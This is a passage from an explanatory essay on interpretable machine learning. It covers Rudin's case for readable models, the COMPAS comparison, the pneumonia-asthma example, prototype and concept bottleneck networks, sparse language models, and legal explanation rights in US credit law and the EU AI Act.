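The first unit has lost 36% of its response to the lesion, and the second now has a negative response that a later layer may process incorrectly. Testing the model on films with the lesion but no marker, before and after the repair, would reveal the loss. On the symmetric squares, group DRO similarly improved accuracy in the rare groups but reduced it in the common ones.

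All these retests need films that were not used in the repair. If the model is meant for other hospitals, some of these films should come from a hospital that supplied no training data.

### Rudin's argument for replacement

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would avoid this cycle of explaining and repairing by using a model people can read in the first place. She objects that post hoc explanations can be wrong about which features the model uses. A perfect explanation would avoid this problem, but people could then use it in place of the original model. An explanation may also be too incomplete to help. She shows heatmaps for a photograph of a husky that look nearly the same whether they mark the evidence for "Siberian husky" or for "transverse flute".

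She then argues that an opaque model is hard to use well even when its predictions are good. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. Its score leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but some may not know they need to. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each had a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) would have at least one.

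People might accept these costs if opaque models were much more accurate, but Rudin denies that they generally are. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules did about as well as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest.

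She explains such results by arguing that a limited set of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. She calls this collection the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied enough, it probably includes a model that people can read, although finding that model may take a lot of computing. She therefore suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task.

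The COMPAS comparison doesn't show that three rules can replace a network with millions of parameters, because COMPAS isn't a deep network. It is secret, but Rudin herself says that experts designed it and that people could probably read it if the company published it. The comparison is still a good argument against paying for a secret model.

A model can be readable without its predictions being justified. The three rules predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man who has never committed an offence, purely because of his age and sex. Anyone can see this and object to it, which is an advantage over COMPAS, but being short doesn't make the model fairer. A readable model from the Rashomon set may also rely on a shortcut, because the models in that set are accurate on data that may contain one.

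### A readable model that learned the asthma rule

Lipton's asthma example comes from a project in the mid-1990s to predict who would die of pneumonia. Doctors wanted to admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each feature. But the researchers decided against using the network on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

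A rule in a less accurate, rule-based model linked asthma to a lower risk. Caruana (2017) reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that doctors at the next project meeting traced the pattern to treatment. Hospitals admitted patients with asthma quickly and often sent them straight to intensive care. A program that used the pattern to send these patients home would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

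The network had presumably learned the same thing, and the researchers knew several ways to correct it. But they worried that they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received special care and so would appear to be at low risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, in which anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible readable model, using records of 14,199 patients. The model computes a risk score

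β + Σ f(xᵢ) + Σ f(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β is a constant, each of the 46 features has its own function f, and ten pairs of features have a joint one. A doctor can look at each function as a graph that shows how, for example, age raises or lowers the score. The model had an AUC of 0.857. Logistic regression had 0.843, and a random forest, which is much harder to read, had 0.846. In this case at least, Rudin is right that readability didn't cost accuracy.

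The new model had learned the asthma rule too. It had also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the old rules had not revealed. The researchers suspect that these patients also get faster and more intensive care. Another graph showed a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen nobody had measured, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. This pattern is useful for predicting deaths in past records, but a program that helps decide on treatment would be relying on a judgement a doctor had already made.

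The graph revealed the asthma rule, but judging the rule required medical knowledge and a decision about what the model was for. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating how many patients will die should keep the rule, because it makes the estimate more accurate. The same rule is dangerous in a model used to decide whom to admit.

A person can correct the model by deleting the asthma function or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training. He doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that other features, such as wheezing, can stand in for asthma, so the model could spread the same pattern over several graphs. If asthma stays in the data, much of the pattern is in one graph, where someone can find and change it.

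The records don't show what would have happened to the patients with asthma without intensive care, so medical knowledge or other studies must determine how far to raise their risk score. The ordinary test set can't check the correction, because its patients with asthma also received intensive care. A model that correctly treats them as high-risk will probably perform worse on it.

### Images and language

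The pneumonia records consisted of 46 measurements that doctors already understood, but a readable image model has to build its own features because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin describes networks that do this with prototypes, which are small parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, such a network compares parts of the new picture with prototypes such as a typical head and a typical throat, and adds up the similarities. This comparison is part of the calculation, not a post hoc explanation. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from.

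But a deep network still decides what counts as similar. A patch of lung could match a prototype because both show the same disease or because both have the contrast typical of one hospital, and the display would look the same either way. Someone reading a prototype network therefore faces much the same question as someone reading a heatmap, and has to answer it with the same edits.

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described in 2020, are designed to use named features. A network estimates concepts that people have chosen, such as "shadow in the lung" and "fluid around the lung", and a simple formula calculates the diagnosis from these estimates alone. A doctor can read the estimates and correct any that are wrong.

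The concept scores can carry information about things other than the concepts they are named for, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the network gives a lung shadow a score of 0.9 on films from Mount Sinai and 0.7 on films from the NIH. A doctor would read both as "yes", but the formula would give the Mount Sinai film a higher risk of pneumonia, so the hospital would have affected the diagnosis. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues warned of this problem in 2021. A tester can round every score to 0 or 1 and see how much accuracy falls, although some of the loss may come from discarding real uncertainty about the concepts. Even without leakage, the first network might detect "shadow" by a shortcut, so the concepts need their own conflict tests.

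Language is harder still, because a model that can discuss medicine, law and the history of Berlin has to store an enormous number of facts, and no three rules will match it. Rudin notes that a large model can still give short explanations of individual decisions, which is the more realistic aim. In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all of their connections set to zero. They could isolate and understand small circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark. Sparser models were easier to read but less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero parameters, far fewer than today's leading language models have.

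Rudin's rule would therefore have different effects in different fields. A developer working with a table of medical measurements or a credit application should have to show that a readable model does worse before using an opaque one. Chatbots have no readable alternative, so the practical options are to repair the model, restrict what people use it for, or give any work that needs a checkable reason to a simpler program.

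### What the law requires people to explain

The US credit rules mentioned earlier require a lender to give the main reasons for turning someone down, and those reasons have to be the factors it actually considered. This makes a readable model attractive. With a model like the one for pneumonia, the lender can find the main reasons by looking at which functions moved the score most. With an opaque model, the lender may have to rely on attributions, and two attribution methods can name different factors for the same refusal.

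The rules don't require a justification, however. Under the official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but must disclose the factor, such as the age of a car, even if its connection with creditworthiness isn't clear to the applicant. A lender whose model had picked up a meaningless pattern could therefore meet the duty to give reasons by truthfully naming the factor. Other laws, such as the ban on discrimination in lending, determine whether the lender may use it.

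Rudin noted that the European Union's data protection law left unclear whether an explanation of an automated decision had to be faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice made this clearer in February 2025, ruling that people can ask for the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by a decision that relied on one of the high-risk systems the Act lists, such as those for hiring or credit. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act as adopted in 2024, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the requirements for high-risk systems.

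An employer could truthfully answer such a request by saying that a program ranked the applicant low because of a gap in her employment. That would tell her what to challenge, but the employer would need separate evidence to show that people with such gaps do the job worse.
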